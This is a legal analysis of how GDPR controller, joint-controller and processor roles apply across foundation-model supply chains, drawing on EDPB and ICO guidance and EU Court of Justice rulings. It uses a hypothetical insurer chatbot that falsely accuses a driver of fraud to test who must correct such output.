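# Controllers and processors in foundation model supply chains

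## The data-protection roles and the companies in a model supply chain

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main European law on the use of information about people. Authorities have enforced it since May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the European Union. The law covers the processing of personal data. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person (the "data subject"), and processing is almost anything a company might do with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. Most of the duties fall on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A *processor*, which handles data for a controller and on its instructions, has fewer duties.

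Foundation models fit awkwardly into this scheme. A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on a very broad body of data and that other companies then put to many different uses, so several firms are usually involved in producing an answer. One may have chosen the training data, another may run the model, and a third may have written the instructions it follows in a particular product. If the answer contains a damaging falsehood about somebody, a regulator will ask which firm is the controller, but the person concerned mostly wants to know which firm can stop the falsehood from appearing, and that may be a different firm.

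### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller is any person, company or public body that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing, meaning why and how personal data is processed. Article 4(8) defines a processor as a person or body that processes personal data on the controller's behalf. The processor must be a separate entity from the controller (a company's marketing department cannot be a processor for its sales department), and it may not use the data for its own purposes. Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a binding written contract normally governs the work. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, known as a sub-processor.

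The standard guidance on how much a processor may decide while remaining a processor is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce the law. The guidelines distinguish essential from non-essential means. *Essential means* are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing, and only a controller may decide them: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who has access to it. *Non-essential means* are practical matters, such as the choice of hardware or software and the details of security measures, which a controller can leave to the processor. In the EDPB's payroll example, an employer tells an outside firm whom to pay, how much, when, and how long to keep the records. The firm remains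 a processor even though it chooses its own software and decides which of its staff have access.

That works well for payroll, but it is harder to apply to a model, because many choices that look technical shape the output. The UK's supervisory authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed the problem in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper that gives its emerging thinking, not final guidance. The ICO counts the choice of training data among the overarching decisions that make a company a controller. It also discusses the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training proceeds, as decisions about the nature of the processing. The EDPB, by contrast, lists software among the details that a processor may decide. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since the ICO also leaves hardware and computing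 resources to processors. But a company that trains a model to a customer's order and chooses the architecture itself could more easily call itself a processor under the EDPB's list than under the ICO's.

Under Article 26, two or more parties are joint controllers when they determine the purposes and means of processing together. They can do this through a common decision or, according to the EDPB's reading of the EU Court of Justice, through "converging" decisions, which complement each other and without which the processing could not happen. In the EDPB's example, a headhunter looks for candidates both in its own database and among the CVs its client has received. The EDPB treats the two firms as joint controllers for the search because neither's part works without the other's, even though they never formally decided anything together. The headhunter alone is the controller for running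 its database, and the client alone is the controller for interviewing and hiring. A firm that has no purpose of its own in the data beyond getting paid is a processor, not a joint controller.

Joint controllers must agree on how to divide their responsibilities, and their shares need not be equal. The EDPB says the division should take into account, among other factors, who is "in a position to effectively ensure" people's rights. This factor is interesting for AI because it is close to a test of who can fix the problem. However, it applies only once the parties are joint controllers, and it guides only the agreement between them. Data subjects can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the agreement says.

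### Facts over contracts, one operation at a time

A company's role depends on what it actually does, so a firm that decides why and how to use data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing firm that signs up as a processor to advertise to a client's customers, then uses the customer list to develop its own business. For that further use, the firm becomes a controller under Article 28(10), and it has also broken the law. The contract is still evidence of each party's role, and a regulator can follow it where there is no reason to doubt that it describes what the parties do.

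A company can be a controller even when it has little say over how a service works. In the EDPB's treatment of standard cloud storage, a large provider writes the terms alone, offers them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and lets customers change almost nothing. The customer is still the controller because it decided to use the service for its own purposes, and the provider is still a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers. In the EDPB's view, a customer that freely accepts the terms takes on full responsibility for compliance, even if it had little bargaining power.

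As a safeguard, the EDPB tells controllers to check beforehand whether a provider allows them enough control. The ICO is less sure that this works for closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's service and cannot inspect. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own product or work, may lack the information they need to influence key decisions. The ICO suggests that they either get that information or recognise that the developer controls part of the processing, alone or jointly with them.

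The role also attaches to the processing operation, not to the company. In the payroll example, the firm passes payment details to a bank, which decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them. The bank is therefore a controller for that step, whatever the payroll firm's role. Similarly, a model developer could be a controller when it gathers training data and a processor when it answers a query on a customer's behalf. However, the EDPB warns that operations that look separate at "micro-level" may be one set with a joint purpose at "macro-level".

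### What each role has to do

The classification would matter little if the duties were similar. They are not.

| Duty | Controller | Joint controllers | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Art. 6) | Needs a lawful ground, such as consent or legitimate interests | Each needs one | Relies on the controller's |
| Information (Arts. 12–14) | Tells people who uses their data, why and on what basis | Agree who tells them | No direct duty |
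| Accuracy (Art. 5(1)(d)) | Takes every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | Both answerable; can divide the work | No direct duty; acts on instructions |
| Data subjects' rights, such as access, correction and erasure (Arts. 15–22) | Decides on requests and answers them, normally within a month | Agree who answers, but people may approach either | Helps the controller answer, as far as possible |
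| Design (Art. 25) | Builds data protection into the processing from the start | Both answerable | No direct duty |
| Impact assessment (Arts. 35–36) | Assesses high-risk processing in advance; consults the authority if a high risk remains | Agree who does what | Helps where necessary and on request |
| Security (Art. 32) | Takes appropriate measures | Both take them | Takes its own measures |
| Breach notice (Arts. 33–34) | Tells the authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely; tells the people affected if the risk is high | Agree who gives notice | Tells the controller without undue delay |
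| Assistance to the controller (Art. 28(3)) | Secures it in the contract | Secure it from any processor they use | Owes it |

Authorities can fine processors as well as controllers, so the duties in the right-hand column are enforceable. But the duties most closely tied to a model's output about people (accuracy, correction and design) belong to controllers, even when a processor helps to fulfil them. The EDPB states explicitly that a controller cannot extend the deadline for answering a request on the grounds that it is waiting for its processor.

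A firm that makes software but processes no personal data itself has none of these roles. Recital 78, in the GDPR's preamble, provides only that such firms should be encouraged to design their products with data protection in mind.

Much of what a processor must do is therefore set by its contract. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe protections that follow the data, with companies required to vet their service providers and limit by contract what those providers do with it. They write that providers feel this more as economic pressure from business partners than as pressure from government. Such pressure presumably works best when a large customer deals with a smaller supplier, but a firm that buys access to a foundation model may be much smaller than the company that supplies it.

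Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package, and on 21 October 2026 the member states announced their negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, they would keep the existing definition of personal data. They also prefer national portals for incident reports to a single European one. Final talks cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, and the current text applies until the institutions agree.

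### The companies and what each can change

A company's ability to repair a model depends on its position in the supply chain. Companies often hold more than one position. For instance, a developer may sell access to its model and also run its own chatbot.

| Company | Part in the chain | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Collects or licenses material for training | The data it supplies from now on; not a model that a developer has already trained |
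| Developer | Chooses the data and trains the model | Training data, architecture and weights; filters; withdrawal of a closed model |
| API provider or cloud reseller | Runs the model on its servers and answers requests from other companies' software | Filters on requests and answers; which versions it offers; who has access. The weights only if it is also the developer or has the developer's permission |
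| Application builder | Turns the model into a product | System instructions, the retrieval system, its own filters, the choice of model; sometimes fine-tuning |
| Deployer | Uses the product in its own business | Its own documents and settings, the tasks it gives the assistant, the decision to stop using it |
| End user | Asks the questions | The question, and whether to believe the answer or pass it on |

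Weights, filters, system instructions and retrieval affect an application's answers in different ways. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Engineers can change them by retraining the model or by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. They cannot delete a sentence from the weights as they could from a database. A filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces certain requests or answers without changing the weights. System instructions are text that the application sends to the model with the user's question to tell it how to behave. In retrieval, software first searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages, so an error in the collection can reappear in the answer.

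These fixes also differ in how widely they apply. A deployer can correct a faulty document in an afternoon, but this improves only its own assistant. Retraining can help everyone who uses the model, but it costs far more and may unintentionally change other behaviour. Filtering out a person's name is quick, but it also suppresses true statements about that person and about anyone who shares the name.

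The ICO observes that deployers are unlikely to control the original training data and, by implication, the model's core behaviour, which favours seeking a remedy from the developer. But the ICO also notes that developers may be unable to guarantee how a model will behave, so having developed a model does not prove control over its output. Control shifts towards deployers with open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A deployer with enough skill and computing power can alter the weights itself, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

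### An insurer's false accusation

Suppose an insurer puts a customer assistant on its website. A software company built the assistant on a closed model, which the model's developer runs on its own servers and sells access to through an API. With each question, the assistant sends the model its system instructions and a few passages from the insurer's documents. A customer who has had a collision types in the other driver's name and asks how the claim will proceed. The assistant's answer includes sensible advice, but also a false statement that the other driver has a conviction for fraud. She repeats this to others, and when the man hears of it, he writes to the insurer to demand a correction.

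The insurer can edit its documents, ask the software company to give the assistant new instructions, or switch the assistant off, but it cannot inspect the model. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but it has no relationship with the man and may never have heard of him. Which company owes him the correction, and can that company stop the assistant from repeating the claim?

The GDPR still applies to the statement even though it is false. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, argues that output naming real people involves personal data whether or not it is correct, and that the accuracy duty applies to it. She describes a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024. ChatGPT had given incorrect information about an individual, and OpenAI, according to the complaint, neither corrected it nor answered a request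 to disclose what data it was using. One company had trained the model, ran it and offered it to the public, whereas different firms do those jobs in the insurer's case. Ruschemeier considers it an open question whether a model's provider and its users are joint controllers for the output.

The GDPR protects living people, so it would generally offer no remedy if the assistant had accused a large limited company of fraud, or someone who had since died, instead of the man. Many serious safety failures involve no personal data, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent or writing insecure code for a power company's control system. An AI agent that wipes a server has probably caused a personal data breach if the server held customer records, but not if it held only engineering drawings. The developer's safeguards against the two accidents may be identical, but the duties in the table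 apply only to the loss of customer records. The EU's AI Act and product liability rules cover some of the failures that the GDPR does not, and they define their own roles.

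## How the EU Court of Justice decides who is a controller

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what "controller" means in EU law. A national court sends it a question about EU law, the Court answers, and the national court then decides the dispute in line with that answer. Other courts in the EU must also follow the answer when they face a similar issue. UK courts may take account of rulings made after 31 December 2020 but need not follow them, according to *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025).

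The eight judgments discussed here arose from disputes about a search engine, a Facebook page, a "Like" button, a pandemic app, an advertising standard, a classified-ads site and a credit score. None classifies the provider of a foundation model, so they apply to model developers only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

Under the Court's test, a company or public body may be a controller if it "exerts influence over the processing" for its own purposes and so takes part in determining the purposes and means. It doesn't have to give written instructions. The ICO has since adopted influence as a test for AI supply chains. But the test concerns influence over how and why data is used, not the ability to repair the result.

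### A search engine's powers and capabilities

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish supervisory authority about Google's search results for his name, which included two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing a property auction connected with his social security debts. The matter had been resolved years earlier. The authority took no action against the newspaper, because it had published the announcement on a ministry's order, but upheld the complaint against Google. Google objected that it indexed whatever it found without separating out personal data, and that it had no knowledge of the data or control over them.

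In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the Court held that Google was the controller for what its search engine did with personal data, because Google decided why and how to run the search engine. This was so even though Google had no control over the newspaper pages at issue. The Court read the definition of controller broadly to ensure "effective and complete protection" of people. It also stressed that a search on a name gathers scattered pages into an overview of a person, and reaches readers who would never have found the originals. Google remained responsible even though publishers could have used technical signals to keep search engines away from their pages.

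Much of this also applies to a developer that collects training data from the web. The developer would struggle to argue that it is not a controller because it gathered everything indiscriminately or because websites could have blocked its crawler, since Google lost on both points. Like a search engine, a model asked about a named person combines information from many sources, though it may add things that were in none of them.

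Under the judgment, however, the operator must meet the law's requirements only "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Court explained this limit in *GC v Google* (2019), in which four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a political aide's relationship with a mayor, and others to reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. The law prohibits or restricts the use of data about people's sex lives and criminal convictions. If those rules had applied to Google in the ordinary way, it would have had to check the web for such material before indexing it.

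The Court refused to exempt search engines from the restrictions, but it changed when the restrictions apply to them. Because Google was responsible for displaying a link to a page, not for the page's existence, the restrictions could apply to it only through a check made after the person concerned had asked for one. In effect, Google could index pages without checking them first.

Developers would presumably like the same treatment. Their argument is reasonable for training data, since they too collect pages that others have published, but it is weaker for output. In the insurer's case, perhaps nobody had published the claim that the other driver had been convicted of fraud. If so, no publisher bears the main responsibility for it.

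The remedies differ as well. Google could remove a link from the results for a name while the article stayed online. The nearest equivalent for a model is a filter on its output. Correcting the weights is difficult partly because of the developer's own earlier choices. In Google's case, the Court did not have to decide whether "capabilities" means what a controller can do on the day of the complaint or what it could have done had it designed the system differently. On the first reading, a developer would benefit from building a system it cannot correct. The duty of data protection by design in Article 25 of the GDPR supports the second reading.

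In both judgments, the Court first identified the controller and then asked what that controller could do. A controller's limited powers can therefore reduce its duties, but neither judgment imposes duties on a company merely because it has the power to help.

### Joint control of a single operation

The Google cases concerned one company's own activity. In 2018 and 2019 the Court considered businesses that had integrated someone else's technology into their own, which is closer to the position of most AI deployers.

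Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a Facebook fan page to promote its courses. The page gave the company anonymous statistics about its visitors, according to a case summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers. The regional supervisory authority, the ULD, ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors that Facebook was collecting their data. The company replied, in essence, that the data processing was Facebook's.

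The Court held the company and Facebook jointly responsible (*The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, 2018). By opening the page, the company had allowed Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices, and it had benefited from Facebook's filters for choosing which statistics to gather. The company was responsible even though it could not see the underlying personal data. ULD (2018) also concluded from the ruling that the authority could act against the local company even though action against Facebook in Ireland was also possible.

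A deployer that builds its service on a closed model can therefore be a controller even if the provider gives it no access to the data. The ULD ordered the education company to take down its page, which the company could do even though it could not change Facebook's cookies. An authority might likewise order the insurer to switch off its assistant.

The Court also held here that joint controllers can bear unequal responsibility, which an authority must assess on the facts. TELFA, a network of law firms, suggests that a page owner could therefore argue that it is formally a controller but has little influence in practice. That argument might reduce its share of the responsibility, but it would still be a controller.

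A year later, *Fashion ID* (2019) set a clearer boundary. Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which caused visitors' browsers to send personal data to Facebook. 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* summarises the Court's reasoning in two main points. First, the retailer had "decisive influence" over the collection and transmission of the data, because neither would have happened without the button. Second, it had at least implicitly accepted the collection and transmission to make its goods more visible on Facebook, so the processing served both companies' economic interests.

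Fashion ID was therefore a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. According to LexBlog, a company is not a controller for earlier or later operations in the chain if it determines neither their purposes nor their means. Arthur Cox's *The perils of plug-ins for website operators* notes that the Court also recognised that a site owner cannot control what data the browser sends. Fashion ID was still a joint controller because it influenced the processing by deciding to install the button.

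This should limit a deployer's responsibility for the developer's own processing. The insurer should not be a controller for the training, because it did not determine why or how the developer trained the model. It should also not be a controller for the developer's later use of customers' questions in its own research, unless the insurer took part in that decision. But the insurer is likely to be a controller for sending the customer's question to the model, and probably for producing the answer, since neither would have happened without its assistant.

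The rule works less well for the man accused of fraud. The insurer is responsible for the output, although the error may come from training, an earlier operation for which only the developer is the controller. Dividing the chain into operations clarifies each company's responsibilities, but a defect in one operation can cause harm in another. This problem did not arise in *Fashion ID*, because the complaint was about the transmission itself, which the retailer could end by removing the button.

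### Commissioning an app and writing an industry's rules

A company can also influence processing without handling any data or hosting anyone's technology. In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre, the NVSC, to acquire a system for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. The NVSC told the company IT sprendimai sėkmei that it had been chosen to create an app, and NVSC staff emailed the company about the questions the app should ask. The app was in app stores by early April, and 3,802 people gave it data before it closed in late May. The NVSC never signed a contract or acquired the app, and ended the procurement for lack of money.

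Lithuania's supervisory authority fined the NVSC €12,000 and the company €3,000 as joint controllers. The NVSC then argued that the company was the sole controller, while the company argued that it was only a processor acting on the NVSC's instructions.

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023), the Court looked at what the NVSC had influenced. The NVSC had commissioned the app for its own public-health purpose, intended it to use personal data, and helped decide the app's questions and their wording. In principle that was enough to make it a controller, even though it had processed no data itself and had not authorised the app's release. It would not be a controller only if it had expressly objected before the app became available to the public. The privacy policy named the NVSC as a controller, but this could support such a finding only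 if the NVSC had agreed to being named.

The Court also clarified that joint controllers must each meet the definition of controller in their own right. If they make separate but converging decisions, each decision must have a tangible effect on the purposes and means of processing. The duty to make an agreement follows from being joint controllers, so companies cannot avoid that status by failing to sign one.

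Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads this as the first ruling by the Court's Grand Chamber, its large panel for important cases, on responsibility for AI tools that use personal data, though she acknowledges that the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. That reading seems generous, since the dispute was about an app that collected people's answers to set questions, and the outcome did not depend on any system that had learned from data. The ruling is still a strong precedent for custom-built AI. A hospital that commissions a diagnostic model and chooses which patients and symptoms it should cover could be a controller for the training even if it never receives the model. Subscribing to a general-purpose model gives a hospital no comparable influence over how the developer trained it.

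Under the same judgment, an authority may fine a controller for what its processor does, unless the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the controller's arrangements, or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be thought to have consented. An authority may fine only intentional or negligent infringements, but a controller cannot plead ignorance if it must have known that its conduct was infringing. This fault requirement applies to fines and does not by itself prevent an authority from ordering a company to bring its processing into compliance. A company may therefore have to correct false output even if it was not careless.

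IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, was even further from the data than the NVSC. It wrote a framework for recording people's choices about advertising in a coded line of characters, the "TC String", which websites and advertising companies could read. The Belgian authority treated it as a controller and fined it €250,000. According to Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024), IAB Europe replied that it did not combine the strings with the IP addresses needed to identify anyone and had no access to its members' data.

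In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court found IAB Europe to be a joint controller with its members. To join, companies had to accept its rules on processing the string that records users' choices, and Ashurst's *CJEU rules on joint controllership in TCF marketing related data processing* traces the association's influence to those rules. As in earlier cases, the association's lack of access to the data made no difference. But its joint control did not automatically extend to what websites and others later did with the recorded choices. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) explains that the association would also have to take part in deciding the purposes and means of that later processing.

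IAB Europe's rules governed how its members recorded and exchanged the personal data in question. A model provider's usage policy that merely forbids harassment has much less influence over what personal data customers process and why, so it is weaker grounds for treating the provider as a joint controller. The case would be stronger if the provider told customers which personal data to submit, how long to keep it and whom to share it with. This may create an awkward incentive, because a provider that imposes detailed privacy safeguards helps its customers but also gives an authority more evidence of its influence. The analogy is weaker still for the developer of an open-weight model. Even if the developer attaches a licence to the weights, a licence that leaves users to choose their own purposes and data has little in common with IAB Europe's advertising framework.

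### A marketplace that must check before it publishes

On 1 August 2018, someone anonymously posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia Digital, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The first court to hear the case awarded her €7,000. The second ruled for Russmedia, reasoning that it merely hosted what users wrote. A third court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

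In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court held that the marketplace Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Russmedia had not written the advertisement at issue and did not know that it was false. But it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, which went beyond providing a service to the advertiser. Woods notes that the Court relied heavily on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, modify and distribute users' content and pass it to partners. Russmedia also set the parameters for distributing advertisements, as Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) points out, and it let advertisers remain anonymous.

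As a controller, a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before it publishes them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse to publish without that person's explicit consent or another exemption. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully, and it cannot rely on the EU rules that shield hosting services from liability for what users post. Woods adds that the data counted as sensitive whether or not the claim was true.

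In *GC v Google*, the Court required a search engine to act only after a complaint, but it held that Russmedia, an online marketplace, had done too little even though it acted promptly on one. The probable reason is that Google linked to pages that were already public, whereas Russmedia made the advertisement public in the first place. An AI assistant looks more like the marketplace in this respect, because its answer may be the first place a falsehood appears. But the answer goes to one customer rather than the whole internet, so the danger of uncontrollable copying, which mattered greatly to the Court, is smaller unless the customer posts the answer online.

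Only some of the required checks would work for a model. An API provider can screen output for statements about a named person's health or sex life, but it has no advertiser whose identity it could verify, and the customer asking the question seldom wrote the falsehood. The claim in the insurer's case concerns a criminal conviction, which also falls outside the category of data at issue in *Russmedia*. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data about convictions separately, so the requirement of explicit consent for sensitive data would not apply to it directly.

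The ruling's reach beyond marketplaces is uncertain. Woods observes that many online services have similarly broad terms and earn advertising revenue from users' content. To her, the Court seems to list its reasons as alternatives, any of which might be enough, but she finds it unclear how many a service must meet. Reed Smith suggests that a platform claiming fewer rights over content could argue that it is not a joint controller. By that reasoning, an API provider that disclaims any right to use its customers' data would have a better argument than a chatbot company that reserves broad rights over conversations.

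### The dispute over broad joint control

Critics had objected to this expansion well before *Russmedia*. In 2018 Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in *Fashion ID* (an independent member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges rule), warned that making everyone responsible may mean that no one is. The company with real control could then avoid responsibility because so many others share the title of controller. TELFA's imagined page owner, a controller with little practical influence, illustrates his concern. Only Facebook can change its cookies, so if people complain about them to thousands of page owners, the owners can do no more than apologise and perhaps close their pages.

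Defenders of the broad approach reply that it changes incentives. Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari (2019), in *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World*, argued that organisations will value data protection more highly if they share responsibility for the outside services they build in. As customers, they would then have a reason to press their suppliers or choose better ones. But the paper also reports, from the authors' earlier work on people's requests to see their data, that many organisations lacked a clear overview of their own data flows and that differences in power made it hard to coordinate.

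De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Case C‑40/17 Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, emphasise that a website owner is liable only for the operations it actually determines. But a person who suffers damage need not work out each company's share. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, and a controller that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them. This helps victims get compensation but does less to prevent further harm, because paying damages does not change the model.

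*Russmedia* has revived the argument in a different form. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) criticises the ruling for weakening the protection that platforms had relied on, and notes that different actors already interpret it very differently. Woods sees a benefit for victims because the ruling makes data protection a more important route to redress, but she is less sure that it will prevent the harm.

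For foundation models, I think which companies share control matters more than how many do. The defenders' argument about incentives depends on deployers having some leverage, either because their provider will negotiate or because they can move to a competitor. A small firm that relies on one closed model may have neither option. If joint control covers that firm but not the developer, Bobek's warning fits well, because the accused man can write to the firm but the firm cannot correct the model. If joint control also covers the developer, he can take his claim to either company, and the developer has to answer for its part. This is much more useful to him, but it requires proof that the developer influences the processing for its own purposes.

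### When a credit score counts as the decision

The Court came closest to placing a duty on the better-informed company in a case about a different article of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

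Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, concerned a credit agency, SCHUFA, whose scores lenders used. If only the lender made a "decision", SCHUFA fell outside the rule. The Court held that calculating the score was itself the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

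The Court reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic of its score. The lender might have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not have the information. The applicant could then be left without an explanation. Treating the score as the decision put the duty to explain on the agency, which had the information. It also made such scoring unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies, with safeguards that include the right to contest the decision.

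A model supply chain is similar, because a developer knows far more about its model than a deployer does and can also say that it only supplies output on which others act. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* predicts that the judgment will force data providers to reveal more about their algorithms, and describes it as the start of a wider legal requirement to explain AI.

But the judgment did not decide who was a controller. The German court, in its question, had already described SCHUFA as a controller passing its score to another controller. The dispute was over whether producing that score amounted to a decision. A model provider that acts as a processor could accept *SCHUFA* in full and still argue that the deployer, as controller, must answer for the decision.

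The conditions of Article 22 narrow the ruling further. Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* points out that the ruling may not apply where the customer relies heavily on factors other than the score. If an employer uses a general-purpose model to score job applicants and rejects everyone below a certain number, the score may well be a decision. But the employer chose the criteria and wrote the instructions, whereas SCHUFA designed and sold its score. A software company that sells a ready-made hiring score is much closer to SCHUFA than the developer of the underlying model is. The insurer's assistant, which told one customer something false about another driver, probably made no decision about that driver.

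The argument from a gap in protection is easier to apply to other cases than the holding. The Court used a similar method in *Google Spain*, where it read "controller" broadly to give people effective protection. A claimant could combine the two to argue that a developer must be a controller because nobody else can explain or correct the model, but the Court has not treated a gap as sufficient on its own. In *Fashion ID* and *IAB Europe*, it declined to extend joint control to operations that the organisation had not influenced, even though the organisation had helped make them possible. A gap can therefore support a broad reading of a developer's purposes and influence where the facts are arguable, but it does not make the developer a controller if those elements are missing.

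Moving the duty upstream also worked in *SCHUFA* because the agency had the information the applicant needed. It knew which factors it used and how much weight it gave them, but chose to keep this secret. The developer of a foundation model can describe its training data and test results, but may be unable to say why the model gave a particular applicant a particular score. If a court placed the duty to explain on the developer, the applicant might still not get an explanation, even though the developer is the company with the most information.

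## Training data, trained weights and released copies

A developer makes its first decisions about personal data when it chooses what training data to collect. Much of that data comes from web scraping, in which software copies content from websites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative models, hire someone else to do it, or reuse an existing dataset.

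### Who is responsible for scraped data

If a developer hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions on which sources and categories of data to collect, the developer will generally be the controller and the firm may be a processor. Like the payroll firm, the scraping firm can choose its own software without becoming a controller, because its client has made the essential decisions. If the developer asked only for a large collection of Spanish news, say, and the firm picked the websites itself, the firm would presumably find it harder to claim that it was a processor.

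When a developer uses a dataset that another company has already scraped, the EDPB treats the two companies as separate controllers in principle, because each decides the purposes and essential means of its own processing. The scraper is not normally responsible for what the developer does with the data. But the companies can be joint controllers if they make these decisions together. In the draft's example, two organisations agree to develop a model and jointly set the criteria for collecting data, then one scrapes the web and the other trains the model. They are jointly responsible for both the scraping and the training.

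The draft expressly leaves out the role of data brokers that scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train a model themselves. A developer that buys a dataset therefore learns more from the draft about its own position than about the seller's.

Suppose a purchased dataset contains the false claim that the other driver in the insurer's case has a conviction for fraud. He can ask the seller to erase it, and the seller can remove it from copies it sells later. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects or erases data must also tell the companies it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer would then know about the error, and only the developer could do anything about a model it had already trained. Because the developer is a controller in its own right, it can't simply send him back to the seller.

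In untargeted scraping, the software follows every link it finds, so a short list of addresses can grow to cover a large part of the internet. The EDPB warns that the controller may then have little idea what personal data it has collected, or about whom, and that a company that later obtains the dataset may have the same difficulty. Both must still be able to show that they comply with the law. To keep the data accurate, the EDPB recommends scraping reliable sources, recording the date of collection and validating the data before training. These steps are far easier for a developer than repairing a finished model, and a deployer cannot take them on the developer's behalf.

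The draft also considers whether developers can benefit from the 2019 ruling in *GC and Others v CNIL*, in which the Court let Google's search engine wait for a complaint before checking for sensitive data. The EDPB says the ruling may be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, in small amounts, while scraping. However, the developer must have taken measures to prevent both the collection and the dissemination of such data, and the EDPB wants each case analysed separately. A developer could therefore plead limited capabilities only if it had already taken the measures available to it. This supports the stricter reading of "capabilities", which counts what a company could have done earlier.

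### Whether the weights contain personal data

Training turns the collected material into weights, and how far the GDPR applies to the finished model depends on whether those weights contain personal data. If they do, storing, copying or running the model is processing, and any company that does so needs a legal role under the GDPR. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) also counts downloading a model, fine-tuning it and uploading it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face as processing in that case. People's erasure requests could then apply to the weights themselves, and even a company that only hosted a copy would be a processor or a controller.

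If the weights contain no personal data, nobody is a controller or processor just for holding the model. The GDPR still applies to the training data and to any personal data in users' questions and the model's answers. A company might have to change the weights if that is the only way to make its answers accurate, but that duty would come from its control over the answers.

In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the position that large language models do not contain personal data. According to Nolte and colleagues, it argued that training transforms personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregated results. The argument has some force, because an engineer can't open a model and find a row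 about a particular person. Whatever the model retains about that person is spread across numbers that also affect its answers about everything else.

The main objection is that the GDPR applies regardless of the information's format. Nolte and colleagues point out that a person can't read the contents of a JPEG or MP3 file directly, yet such files are personal data if someone can be identified from them. If a model outputs a person's telephone number in response to an ordinary question, it seems strange to conclude that the model doesn't contain the number.

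National authorities had not agreed on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous when the Irish authority asked the EDPB for its view in September 2024. The board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous. Some can't be, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate his voice. The board noted that even models not designed to reveal personal data may retain information from the training data "absorbed" in their parameters, and told authorities to decide case by case whether these models are anonymous.

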